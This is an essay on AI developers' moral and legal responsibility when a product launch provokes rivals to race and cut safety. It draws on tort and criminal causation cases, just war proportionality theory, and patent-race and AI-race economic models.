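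The first act can even be the riskier one. A referee gave Bazargan-Forward an example in which the first act has a 95 per cent chance of leading one person to do something dangerous and a five per cent chance of leading another person to do it instead. The dangerous act has a 95 per cent chance of causing harm if the first person does it, but only a five per cent chance if the second does. The earlier agent therefore creates a risk of about 90 per cent. If the second person is the one who acts, they add a risk of only five per cent. Similarly, a developer might expect its launch to alarm a reckless competitor and find that only a careful one responds. The careful competitor then takes a much smaller risk than the developer took in launching.

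So anyone who thinks a rival's choice reduces the first developer's responsibility by more than this discount needs another explanation. Kadish called the law's attitude part of an "ingrained view of the world" but admitted that its source was "a bit mysterious". Bazargan-Forward calls the idea "an intuition in search of a foundation", a phrase from Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982).

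### The second agent's further wrong

Bazargan-Forward offers a different explanation of why the second agent seems worse. The vandal wrongs the worker as well as the owners of the damaged property. Suppose the worker remembers the keys that evening, turns on a security camera and watches her approach. If she walks away, his carelessness causes no damage. If she drives off in the bulldozer, he becomes a contributor to the damage, and if she escapes, the owners can demand compensation from him. He is at her mercy, whereas he can only give her the chance to steal the bulldozer and cannot make her do it.

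The claim is that the vandal wrongs the worker because she uses his act for a wrongful end that he rejects, exposes him to liability by doing so, and could avoid this by doing what she ought to do anyway. It does not imply a right never to become liable through what other people do. Bazargan-Forward thinks this can affect how much force others may use against a second agent like the vandal. Suppose the only way to prevent some harm is to break her wrist, and the harm is slightly too small to justify that much force. Sparing a first agent like the worker from liability is a further benefit, which may be enough to justify breaking her wrist.

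This sounds odd when the first person has behaved outrageously. In another of Bazargan-Forward's cases, a lazy man gets rid of his gun collection by throwing it out of his car in a high-crime district, and somebody picks up one of the guns and commits a murder. It is hard to see the man as one of the murderer's victims. Bazargan-Forward says the murderer did wrong him, but that the man would be a hypocrite to complain after showing so little regard for anyone's safety.

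A second wrong by the rival does not make the first developer's conduct any better. The argument assumes that the first agent remains responsible, because the vandal couldn't make the worker accountable if her choice had relieved him of all responsibility. It may also help explain the appeal of screening. If the rival has committed two wrongs and the first developer only one, people comparing them may take the rival's greater guilt as a sign that the first developer has none.

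The argument fits some rivals better than others. A rival that builds a dangerous system with a published method uses the first developer's work for an end the developer may reject. A rival that rushes out of fear after the first developer's launch does not use the launch as a means, so it is less clear that it wrongs the developer in this way. The developer could also wrong the rival. Blomberg suggests that Stringer may have wronged Omar by corrupting him, and a developer that deliberately goaded a cautious competitor into recklessness might likewise owe that competitor something.

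### Whether responsibility fades along a chain

Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, attacked the idea of chain-breaking causes in *The Metaphysics of Causal Intervention* (2000), which Bazargan-Forward singles out among criticisms of Hart and Honoré's defence of their principle. According to Beebee's *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation* (2013), Moore's basic position is that when the law uses causation to decide who is liable, it should refer to a real relation that does not depend on what anyone thinks. If Moore is right, a free act breaks a causal chain only if something about the act actually stops an earlier cause from having its effect. It is not enough that people commonly talk as if free acts do this.

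A case in Moore's entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt that the freedom of a later choice is what relieves the first person of responsibility. A man puts a bomb beside a prison wall to help some inmates escape, knowing that the blast will almost certainly kill a guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. Then either a passing stranger relights it because he wants to see an explosion, or lightning does. Under the usual legal doctrines, the man has not caused the guard's death in either version. Lightning has no free will, so the reason common to both versions seems to be that nobody would have expected the fuse to be relit. It is not nearly so surprising when a company hurries to follow a competitor's launch.

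Moore also holds that causation comes in degrees and can gradually diminish to nothing over a long series of events. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may have been necessary for many things that happened this morning, but it would be silly to hold him responsible for them. Alexander (2011), in *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law*, doubts that metaphysics can settle the law's standard puzzles about causation, and finds that treating causation as a matter of degree has counterintuitive results. If he is right, defenders of screening must justify their rule by the good it does, but they don't have to find a natural break in the causal chain.

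The philosopher Adam Hosein has proposed that each person who comes between a contribution and the resulting harm reduces the contributor's responsibility, and does so more if that person acts with a clear head and under little pressure. He was writing about whether civilians who contribute to an unjust attack in war become liable to defensive killing, as the soldiers who carry it out do. On this view, a friend who lends a murderer a gun is still liable, but a worker many steps back in the supply of weapons may not be. Applied to AI, the proposal would mean that one rival's choice reduces the first developer's responsibility without removing it, and that a long series of choices reduces it further.

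A reply to Hosein compares two ways that ten people could burn down a house with its owner trapped inside. In one, they pass logs along a line and the last person throws them on the fire. In the other, they stand in a circle and each throws logs on the fire directly. Everyone knows about the owner in both cases. Hosein's proposal implies that the people at the back of the line are less responsible than they would be in the circle, which is hard to believe. A defender could say that the example has no bearing on competitors, because the ten are working together. But someone who tells the Nazi authorities where a Jewish neighbour is hiding isn't working with the officials in that way, and it seems wrong to say that his responsibility shrinks with every official who handles the report.

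Long chains may seem to weaken responsibility because people far from the outcome usually know less about what their contribution will lead to. A shop assistant who sells a gun rarely knows what the buyer will do with it, whereas a friend who lends one for a robbery does. But adding people to a chain does not always make the outcome less likely; for example, four relay runners are more likely than one exhausted runner to get a baton to the finish.

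The dispute is about people who supply a means, so its examples apply more directly to a developer that enables its rivals than to one that provokes them. It is also about liability to be killed, which requires a great deal of responsibility. A person with much less responsibility could still owe money or help. Likewise, a developer could be responsible enough to have to pay towards safety research, but not enough to justify anything harsher.

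### Certainty, fair warning and other people's wrongs

Defenders of screening can appeal to legal certainty. Blomberg concedes that something like Glanville Williams's autonomy doctrine may be good policy for courts. A court judges from the outside and after the fact, and often can't tell what someone in Stringer's position foresaw. Lies, threats and orders are evidence of ill will and control, whereas telling the truth is not. For the same reason, outsiders should look for evidence before blaming AI companies, since they seldom know what a laboratory expected its rivals to do. But a director who knows what she expected can't excuse herself on the ground that a court could never prove it.

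The English doctrine has also been uncertain in practice. *Novus Actus and Beyond*, which criticises it, discusses the case of Wallace, who poured acid over her former lover as he slept. After many months of pain and worsening disability, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it was lawful, and his doctors carried it out. The trial judge ruled that there was no murder case for the jury, but the Court of Appeal held that the jury should decide whether the victim's suicide was reasonably foreseeable. The jury then convicted Wallace only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent. In an earlier case, *Blaue*, the court held that a stabbing victim's considered refusal of a blood transfusion for religious reasons did not break the chain of causation, whereas in Kennedy's case an addict's choice to inject himself did break it.

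A second argument for screening is fair warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the unfairness of surprising people with liability among the interests that courts might weigh when deciding how far legal causation extends. A company can read the law and control its own staff, but it can't control a competitor and may not know that the competitor is about to act recklessly. This is a good objection to holding developers responsible for everything that follows from their launches. It has much less force for a company that discussed its rival's likely response before choosing the launch date, because that company had warning of the risk.

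Defenders can also point out that if a developer had to answer for every reaction to its work, it would have to study each competitor's temperament before publishing anything, and cautious people might stop doing useful work. Chains of necessary conditions also have no natural end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that Henry VIII's obesity was probably necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada.

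Opponents of screening need not accept anything so broad. Blomberg blames people for an outcome only if their own act was wrong, and the first agents Bazargan-Forward discusses have done something careless or worse. Under either account, a developer that took reasonable care over a worthwhile release would not be to blame merely because a competitor panicked. Companies would still have to give some thought to competitors they can't control, but they already do so when they set prices and choose release dates, so the extra burden need not be large.

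### Foreseeing acceleration without wanting it

A developer's launch may provoke a rival to accelerate even though the developer would rather avoid that. Stringer likewise gives Omar a motive, but he wants Mouzone dead. The construction worker, like the developer, does not want the damage, but he supplies a means rather than a motive. Neither case quite matches the developer's, so its responsibility has to be argued for separately.

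Suppose that a detective, instead of Stringer, tells Omar who killed the person he loved, because she believes bereaved people have a right to the truth. She thinks there is the same 0.8 probability that Omar will kill Mouzone, and she dreads it. Blomberg's principle about outcomes no longer applies, because she does not intend the death. But he adapted it from a principle of Carolina Sartorio's that requires only foresight. Under Sartorio's principle, the detective can be responsible for the killing, in the sense that it would be appropriate to blame her for it if she had acted wrongly.

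Whether she acted wrongly depends on her alternatives. If her colleagues are going to arrest Mouzone in the morning, she could wait a day, and telling Omar tonight shows little concern for Mouzone's life. On Blomberg's account, indifference is enough for blame, even if she does not want the killing. If Omar would learn nothing for years unless she told him, and she has already done what she can to protect Mouzone, it is much harder to fault her. Omar is equally free in both cases, so his freedom does not explain the difference.

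Even a developer that was wrong to launch is not to blame for everything its rival then does. If Omar kills Mouzone with a brutality Stringer had no reason to expect, Blomberg does not blame Stringer for the brutality. Similarly, a developer that expected its rival to bring a release forward by a month would be to blame for the earlier release, but not for the rival's unforeseeable decision to disband its safety team as well.

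Someone who meant no harm can still be liable, like the construction worker, who must compensate the owners if the vandal escapes. But he was negligent, so his case does not settle what a developer owes if it launched for good reasons and took care.

The clearest candidates for blame are developers that could have avoided most of the danger with little sacrifice. For example, a laboratory might know that its rival will finish an important round of safety tests in three weeks, but will abandon them if it sees an impressive demonstration before then. If the laboratory gives the demonstration anyway because it has booked a stage at a trade fair, it has treated the tests as less important than the booking, even though it doesn't want the rival to abandon them. A laboratory that released the same model because hospitals urgently needed it during an epidemic would have a much better justification,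 even if the rival reacted in the same way.

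## Rivals' responses that were foreseen, pressured or provoked

Even if a free choice normally relieves an earlier agent of responsibility, courts make an exception when that choice was the very danger the earlier agent should have guarded against. The best-known English example is the House of Lords' decision in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970). In September 1962, three officers took trainees from a Borstal, an institution for young offenders, to an island in Poole Harbour. The officers had orders to keep the trainees under control but went to bed instead. Seven trainees escaped in a yacht and hit another, whose owners sued the Home Office, the government department responsible for the officers.

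The Home Office argued that nobody is liable for a wrong committed by another competent adult who is not acting on their behalf. Lord Reid replied that the owners were complaining about the officers' own carelessness. Five of the seven trainees had escaped from Borstals before, and the officers knew or should have known that they would probably try again, take a boat and damage something. Reid held that a later act, innocent or criminal, does not excuse earlier carelessness if that act is "the very kind of thing" likely to follow.

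Reid also relied on a Scottish case of 1889 that more closely resembles a product launch. A promoter, Moss, advertised that a balloon would come down at a recreation ground. The balloon landed in a nearby field, and the crowd broke down the gates and fences and ruined the crops. Moss had no control over the crowd and said he had not wanted people there, but the court let the claim against him go ahead because he would be liable if the damage was the natural and probable result of his advertisement.

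American law has a similar rule. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements. The Supreme Court of California quoted a section of the first Restatement under which a third person's act does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that act is "one of the hazards which makes the actor negligent". *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302* treats the foreseeable action of a third person the same way as that of an animal or a force of nature. Courts still use the rule. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) describes a lower court's ruling that even a crime does not break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable and the harm fell within the scope of the risks the defendant should have foreseen.

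Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, show that the third Restatement gives little weight to whether the later act was freely chosen. In their example, a carelessly built car stalls on a railway line. In one version a train driver in a foul mood deliberately runs into it, and in another a sinkhole swallows it. The manufacturer escapes liability in both versions because nobody could reasonably have foreseen either event. The driver's malice helps the manufacturer only because it was unforeseeable. A company's decision to speed up after a competitor's launch is much easier to foresee.

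Goldberg and Zipursky think this Restatement misdescribes what courts do. If it were right, they say, a woman who met a date at a bar could be liable when her jealous former boyfriend beat the date there, provided she knew that her former boyfriend was violent and sometimes drank at that bar. In 1994 an Iowa court ruled for the defendant on similar facts. But their objection is about who can sue whom, and they treat the moral duty not to enable other people's wrongs as a separate question.

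The tort rule also seems to conflict with Kennedy's acquittal, since Kennedy was acquitted because the man who injected himself did so by free choice. Simester accepts that criminal law and tort law differ here. If an attacker leaves a man unconscious in a dangerous part of a city, and a member of a rival gang finds him and shoots him, the attacker has not killed him in criminal law but will typically be liable in tort. Simester's reason is that nobody should be able, by their own deliberate choice, to make someone else guilty of a crime. This is a good reason not to convict a first developer of its rival's wrongs, but a much weaker reason to excuse the developer from paying towards prevention.

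### What a developer must have foreseen

Reid thought the later act had to be very likely, not just foreseeable. He said that someone who buys a lottery ticket can foresee winning, but winning is not the probable result. Weinrib, in *Causation, Care and Criminals*, found this change of test startling and pointed out that Reid had cited only two of the many cases on intervening acts.

Lord Denning rejected Reid's test in the England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981). A council digging a trench broke a water main, and the water washed away the soil under Mrs Lamb's house. The house became unsafe, the tenant left, and squatters did nearly £30,000 of damage. Denning thought Reid's test made defendants liable for too much, since an escaped prisoner is very likely to commit many crimes far from the prison. He also thought it sometimes made them liable for too little. In an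 earlier case, a decorator who left a front door unlocked had to pay after a thief walked in, even though the theft was foreseeable but hardly likely.

A fixed threshold of likelihood works badly for AI because the possible harms differ so much in size. Suppose one launch has a 10 per cent chance of starting a rush that would add five percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and another has a 90 per cent chance of starting a rush that would add 0.1 points. The first launch adds 0.5 points of expected risk and the second adds 0.09, yet only the second makes a rush "very likely". A developer deciding whether to launch should therefore consider how bad rivals' reaction would be as well as how likely it is.

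Denning also thought foreseeability was an inadequate test, and he treated the limits of liability as a matter of policy. He said that keeping the squatters out had been Mrs Lamb's job, and that house insurance usually covers such losses anyway. The same approach gives a different result for AI. Making sure a laboratory is careful is the laboratory's own job, and perhaps a regulator's, but the people it endangers can't protect themselves as Mrs Lamb could have, and no insurer could compensate them after a catastrophe.

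The developer must also have been able to foresee that some rival would respond, though not necessarily which one. In the balloon case, one judge accepted that nobody could easily have predicted which field the balloon would land in, but farmland surrounded the recreation ground, so it was bound to land on some of it. Likewise, if five rivals each have an independent 20 per cent chance of reacting to a launch, no particular rival is likely to react, but there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will.

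The developer has to foresee, however, a response that makes catastrophe more likely, such as a shorter period of testing. Foreseeing that somebody will respond in some way isn't enough, because a rival might cut its prices or advertise more, which endangers nobody. The developer doesn't have to foresee that the rival will be reckless, in the sense of knowing about the danger and ignoring it. The Borstal officers needed to expect trainees to handle a boat badly, even if the trainees sincerely believed that they could sail. Evidence of a rival's past recklessness still matters, because it makes a dangerous response easier to predict.

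These legal rules remove an excuse, but they don't establish whether the first party did anything wrong. The officers were already at fault for going to bed, but a first developer may have done nothing careless apart from prompting a rival to respond.

### Whether competition makes a choice less than free

The Lords in Kennedy's case named duress and necessity among the exceptions to their rule about free choices. If competition works the same way, a company that pressures a rival into hurrying may still be responsible for the results of the rival's choice. Simester compares an ordinary influence on someone's decision to a ping-pong ball dropped into a turbulent stream. The person who drops the ball affects where it starts, but so many currents then act on it that the person can't be said to have sent it down any particular channel. A serious threat is more like a ball with an engine. If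 fear of the threat dominates a person's motives, the threat causes the choice, even when giving in is rational.

In a standard case of duress, a gunman orders a taxi driver to take him away from a robbery. The driver decides to obey, but the gunman had no right to threaten her, and she would risk death by refusing. Lord Reid remarked in *Dorset Yacht* that competition entitles traders to damage their rivals' interests by promoting their own, so an ordinary product launch is not a wrongful threat, even if a rival loses customers to the better product. The rival can also refuse to hurry without risking anyone's death.

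A plea of necessity does not require a threat from anyone. Someone who burns a strip of a neighbour's land to stop a forest fire does a smaller harm to prevent a larger one. A laboratory that pleads necessity must therefore compare what it would lose by waiting with the harm its haste may do to other people. Suppose that hurrying saves it from bankruptcy but makes a catastrophe that would kill everyone 0.1 percentage points more likely. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is eight million lives, and no company's survival is worth that many. The plea could succeed only if the laboratory showed that its survival would reduce the risk to everyone by more than its haste increased it.

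Military competition can come closer to duress. If one state credibly threatens to conquer another, the threatened state stands to lose lives and self-government, and the threat is itself a wrong. If the threatened state then rushes an unsafe weapon into service, the state that made the threat bears much of the responsibility. But demonstrating a powerful model is not a threat of invasion, and a government may exaggerate the danger to win money for its own programme. Haste also endangers people in countries that threatened nobody, so even a state under real threat has a reason to choose the least dangerous defence available.

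A company that says it "had no choice" usually means that the alternatives would have hurt it too much, not that it had none, and outsiders can check this. They can ask how much revenue the company would have lost by delaying three months, whether investors had really threatened to leave, and whether the company had proposed a mutual delay to its competitors. If it never estimated what it would lose by waiting, it has little basis for saying that the loss would have been unbearable.

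A company's responsibility may also depend on how it came to be under pressure. In *Provocateurs* (2013), the criminal law theorist Kimberly Ferzan discusses people who create the conditions of their own defence. In one example, a man recklessly starts a fire and then has to destroy someone's property to make a firebreak. He is right to make the firebreak, but he still bears some responsibility for the property because he started the fire. A company that chooses to enter a race and later says that the race forces it to cut corners is in a similar position. Cutting corners may be the best option left, but the company helped to make the alternatives so bad.

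A developer that says competition forced it to launch also has trouble relying on screening. If competition leaves it no real choice, its own launches presumably leave its competitors none either, and their unfree choices don't screen it from responsibility. If its competitors can resist the pressure, it can too, so its excuse fails. It could avoid this problem by showing that it was much weaker than they were, for example because it would run out of money in a month while they had reserves for years.

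Pressure that falls short of duress can still make a rival less blameworthy, since it is harder to be careful when being careful means giving up a lot. But the blame does not necessarily move to the first developer, which may only have made a good product. Whether the first developer is to blame depends on whether it was wrong to put the rival in that position.

### Wrongful and innocent provocation

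Ferzan's clearest example of provocation is Iago, who falsely tells Othello that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful. Othello then kills her. Iago gives Othello a new reason to act and also impairs his judgement by making him jealous. Ferzan thinks either can be enough for blame. Someone who hires a killer gives him a reason but leaves his judgement intact, while someone who secretly drugs a driver impairs her judgement without giving her a reason to drive. A product launch normally gives a rival a reason. Repeatedly taunting a competitor's proud chief executive might also impair his judgement.

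Ferzan also holds that Iago must try to stop Othello if he can, even if this requires some sacrifice, because he created the danger. By the same reasoning, a developer that had wrongfully provoked a rival would have to try to reduce the resulting danger, perhaps by sharing its safety methods, offering to delay its own next release, or paying for outside tests of the rival's model.

Most of her article concerns people who provoke attacks on themselves. A white supremacist goes to the funeral of a Black civil rights leader and shouts racist abuse until furious mourners rush at him. The mourners are wrong to attack him, but he may not shoot them in self-defence. Ferzan's reason is that he knowingly created an unjustifiable risk of being attacked. A man who uses a racial slur without knowing what it means is not a provocateur in her sense, because he is unaware of the risk. Someone who leaves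 home knowing that a bully is waiting outside is not a provocateur either, because people are entitled to leave their homes.

Ferzan does not require that the provocateur want the attack. If Iago had lied only to torment Othello, knowing that Othello might kill Desdemona, she would still hold him liable. The same would apply to a developer that knew a rush was likely but did not want one.

Ferzan reports a disagreement between Antony Duff and Michael Moore about how far people must take account of what others will do. Duff argues that another person's conduct is sometimes none of one's business. For example, a doctor who prescribes contraceptives to a young patient can reasonably focus on the patient's medical needs and leave aside whether the prescription makes underage sex easier. Moore replies that people may often take risks themselves but may not impose them on others. Someone may choose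 to jog across Central Park at night, but is not similarly free to send another person across it for cigarettes. Ferzan partly agrees with both, and admits that she has no full account of when a person may ignore a foreseeable wrong.

Moore's distinction is more useful here, because a developer that provokes a rival puts everyone at risk. But it can't settle the matter alone, since many ordinary acts could provoke someone into harming third parties. Suppose a woman opens a bakery next door to an old one, and the old baker burns her building down, injuring the tenants upstairs. She is not responsible for the fire, because she had a right to open a shop and competition between bakers rarely leads to arson. Even if she had known that he had burned down two earlier competitors' shops, she would not have been obliged to stay away, though she would have owed the tenants a warning and ought to have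 told the police.

An AI company that joins the field can cite the bakery case in its defence, but two things weaken the comparison. Arson is a crime and an unusual response to competition, whereas working faster is lawful and normal. The baker's tenants can also call the fire brigade. A closer case would be a town with a single fireworks factory, whose owner lets each batch cool overnight because he has no competitors. A second manufacturer plans to open, knowing that the owner will skip the cooling to keep his customers and that an explosion could destroy the town. The newcomer has the same general right to trade as the baker, but it would be strange to say that the skipped cooling does not concern him. He might go ahead if both factories first agreed to cool each batch overnight.

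### Whether an enemy's response counts against going to war

Writers on the ethics of war have examined a similar problem in detail. Just war theory requires a war to be proportionate, meaning its harm must not be excessive compared with the good it achieves. Hurka's *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005) asks whether this includes harm that other people wrongly choose to do in response.

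One of Hurka's examples is an arms race. A country attacked by its eastern neighbour knows that if it defends itself successfully, its western neighbour will see how useful an army is and build one. This will alarm a country further west, and those two countries will eventually fight. Hurka thinks nobody would condemn the first country for defending itself. Many people would explain this by saying that the later war is the neighbours' responsibility. But he adds that the danger of further violence is a better objection to a country that intervenes from outside than to one under attack. An entrant to the AI field is usually more like the outsider, since nobody was attacking it when it decided to enter.

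Hurka rejects the view that another's wrongful choice removes all responsibility. In 1968 the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, which gave NATO a just cause for war. If the Soviet response counted for nothing, there would have been nothing objectionable about NATO going to war knowing that a global nuclear war would follow. He is less sure about the opposite view, that every resulting harm counts in full, because it gives full weight even to the deaths of enemy suicide bombers.

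Hurka also considers reducing the weight of such harms only in some cases. One option is to discount a harm when the person who chooses it also suffers it, as a suicide bomber does. Another is to add a discount when the later choice only affects how much harm the first act does, as when a government fails to repair water plants that its enemy has bombed. Neither discount would help a first developer much. The public would suffer the harm from a rival's haste without having chosen it, and the rival's dangerous system is a new source of harm, like the Soviet missiles, and does not just worsen damage the first developer had already done. Hurka leaves the choice between these views open.

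*Proportionality, Territorial Occupation, and Enabled Terrorism* (Bazargan, later Bazargan-Forward, 2012) names three positions on harms that an enemy commits in response. On the Permissive View, these harms do not count at all. On the Restrictive View, they count with no discount for having passed through another's choice, and on the Intermediate View they are discounted for that reason. The choice among these views can decide whether an AI release is acceptable. Suppose that a release would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points by improving safety research, but raise it by 0.3 points through a rival's response. The release counts as a net reduction in risk of 0.2 points on the Permissive View and a net increase of 0.1 points on the Restrictive View. On an Intermediate View that discounts the rival's contribution by half, it counts as a net reduction of 0.05 points.

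Bazargan's objection to the Permissive View is hard to answer. Suppose that someone can save ten innocent people either by killing one innocent person or by doing something that will lead others to murder a million. If the murders are ignored, the second option counts as less harmful, and the rescuer must take it. The Restrictive View also has a problem, because it might make even the war against Nazi Germany disproportionate. That war may have caused more harm than it averted, and the Allies would have had to count everything that Germany did while fighting them.

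Bazargan is sympathetic to the Intermediate View but argues that the discount disappears when someone has a special duty to prevent the harm. For example, the police might be able to stop a serial killer by arming and releasing a former associate who hates him and is a less prolific killer herself. Bazargan thinks this would be wrong even if it saved lives, because preventing murders is their job. An army that occupies a country has a similar duty to its civilians, so it must give full weight to the terrorism that its presence provokes. An explicit promise can also create such a duty, so a laboratory that has promised the public to make AI safer, or to avoid starting a race, has a weaker claim to a discount than a company that promised nothing.

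The Czechoslovakia case shows how to count a harm that comes about through somebody else's choice, and the same answer applies to any act that could start a chain of events that large. A defender of first developers might object that war is a poor guide, because going to war means killing people and releasing software does not. That difference affects how much justification each act needs, but not how to count the harm that comes about through others' choices.

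### When joining the AI field is wrongful provocation

Under Ferzan's condition, an entrant that alarms an incumbent by joining the field acts wrongly only if it knows that it is creating a risk of a dangerous reaction and the risk is unjustifiable. Whether the risk is justifiable depends on what the entrant expects to achieve and whether it could achieve it less provocatively. A group that wants to improve safety might be able to do its research without building competing models, or build them without announcing that it means to be first. If its work requires its own frontier models and the expected gain in safety exceeds the danger of the reaction, its entry may be justified even though it foresaw the reaction.

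The arguments about foresight, pressure and provocation suggest six questions to ask about a real case:

1. Did a rival speed up or take more risk because of the first developer's act, and by how much?
2. Did the developer expect a dangerous response from some rival, or have good reason to expect one?
3. Did it lie to the rival, threaten it or deliberately inflame it?
4. Did the expected benefits to other people outweigh the expected danger, including the danger from rivals?
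5. Could it have secured most of those benefits in a way that gave rivals less reason to hurry?
6. Had it promised to prevent this kind of danger, and what did it do to limit the danger once the rival reacted?

If the answer to the first question is no, the developer did not contribute to any acceleration, though it may still be to blame for risking it. If the answer to the second is no, the developer is hard to blame for the rival's haste, but an agreement could still oblige the developer to pay. A lie or a threat counts heavily against the developer even when its aims were good, because it also weakens the claim that the rival chose freely. The answers to the fourth and fifth questions will usually determine whether an honest entrant acted wrongly. The best evidence on both is what the entrant's founders wrote before entering, when they did not yet know how their rivals would respond.

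## What race models and experiments predict when a competitor joins

A rival may respond to an entrant by speeding up, carrying on as before, or spending less because its chance of winning has fallen. Economists studied this question in companies competing for a patent, long before people worried about an AI race.

### Two patent races

In two models from around 1980, several companies try to make the same invention, and the first to succeed takes a prize worth *V*. A company that spends *x* succeeds at a rate *h*. If *h* is 0.5 a year, the company needs two years on average. The interest rate *r* makes a later prize worth less. The success rates of the company's rivals add up to *a*, which goes up when another company joins.

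Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, assumed that each company pays *x* once, at the start. Its expected profit is then

*hV*/(*r* + *a* + *h*) − *x*

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, a reformulation of Loury's model, assumed that a company keeps paying *x* every year until somebody wins. Its expected profit becomes

(*hV* − *x*)/(*r* + *a* + *h*)

This small change can reverse the effect of competition. In Lee and Wilde's version, a company's best spending always rises with *a*. A fast rival will end the race soon, so the company expects to pay for less time, and spending at a higher rate costs it less than in a long race. In Loury's version, the company has already paid, so it saves nothing when a rival wins early. Its best spending rises with *a* only while its own success rate *h* is greater than *r* + *a*. When *h* is below *r* + *a*, its chances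 are so poor that more competition leads it to spend less.

Suppose that *h* is the square root of *x*, that *V* is 10, and that money is in billions of dollars and time in years. Write *k* for *r* + *a*. Setting the derivative of profit to zero gives √*x* = √(*k*² + 10*k*) − *k* in Lee and Wilde's model, and √*x*(*k* + √*x*)² = 5*k* in Loury's. The best spending is then:

| *r* + *a* | Lee and Wilde (paid each year until someone wins) | Loury (paid once) |
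|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 0.57 |

These figures treat the rivals' efforts as fixed. When identical companies adjust to each other and *r* is 0.1, Loury's model predicts spending of 0.53 for a lone company, 1.25 each for two, 1.09 each for three and 0.79 each for five. The first entrant therefore speeds up the incumbent, while the second slows both existing companies. The invention still arrives earlier with every entry, after an average of 1.4 years with one company, 0.45 with two and 0.32 with three. Loury showed that this pattern holds generally once there are at least two equal companies, provided each cuts back only slightly when another spends more. In Lee and Wilde's model, every entry raises everyone's spending, from 0.82 for a lone company to 11.3 each for two and 16.1 each for three.

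In Loury's model, then, someone who joins a crowded field makes the invention arrive sooner without causing rivals to speed up. The extra speed comes from the entrant's own work, so the entrant can't blame it on a rival's free choice. With these numbers, a company's spending rises most in both models when it gets its first rival. So a founder who joins a field with one serious company could foresee a stronger reaction than a founder who joins a field of ten.

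AI companies have both kinds of cost. A company that buys a computing cluster has spent the money whether or not a rival beats it, as in Loury's model, but it can stop paying for rented computers and some of its staff, as in Lee and Wilde's. Both models end the race at the first win, whereas AI companies keep competing after a rival releases a better product. Both also keep the prize fixed, but an entrant may convince a rival that the prize is bigger than it had thought. In the Loury example, raising *r* + *a* from 1 to 5 cuts the rival's best spending from 1.25 to 0.57. If the rival also comes to believe the prize is worth 20 instead of 10, its best spending rises to 1.6.

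The early patent models can't show whether a faster race is more dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out that research in these models creates no shared risk of disaster. A company that loses the race loses its money, but nobody else is worse off.

### Adding safety to the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI and can gain speed by giving up safety. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

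Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Every team has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises that chance by *ε*/*μ*, and winning rather than losing to another team is worth *se* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain, *εse*/*μ*, equals the loss, *ε*/*n*, when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). Teams stop cutting at that point, so the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

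With *e* and *μ* both at 1, the risk is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. A team with no competitors would gain nothing by cutting safety, so the second team's arrival raises the risk from zero to 50 per cent.

Information changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, because they have little hope of winning otherwise. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead: it can afford to be careful if it is far ahead, but not if the second team is close behind. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these risks of disaster when enmity is 1:

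| What each team knows | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 10, two teams | *μ* = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

When *μ* is high, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little, so the risks on the right are much lower. More teams usually mean more danger, except in the middle row, where teams know only their own capability. There, when skill matters a great deal, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

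More information also usually raises the risk, but not always. With two teams and both *e* and *μ* at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if each knows both teams' capabilities. The risk is lowest, at 50 per cent, when neither team knows either capability.

The model therefore distinguishes joining the field, which adds a team, from demonstrating a system, which shows the other teams how capable the first developer is. A demonstration could make the other teams rush more or less. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds two opposing effects when states learn about one another's capabilities. They may discover that they are too far apart for haste to matter, or so close that haste could decide the race.

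These percentages are not forecasts. The teams in the model differ only in capability, they run one race, and only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas real companies release one system after another and can see some of what their competitors are doing. The model does show that an entrant can raise the risk without being reckless or malicious, by giving an incumbent a competitor it could lose to.

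In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety while trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If the same total resources are split among more companies, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, companies may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, and taking part gives them a chance of winning.

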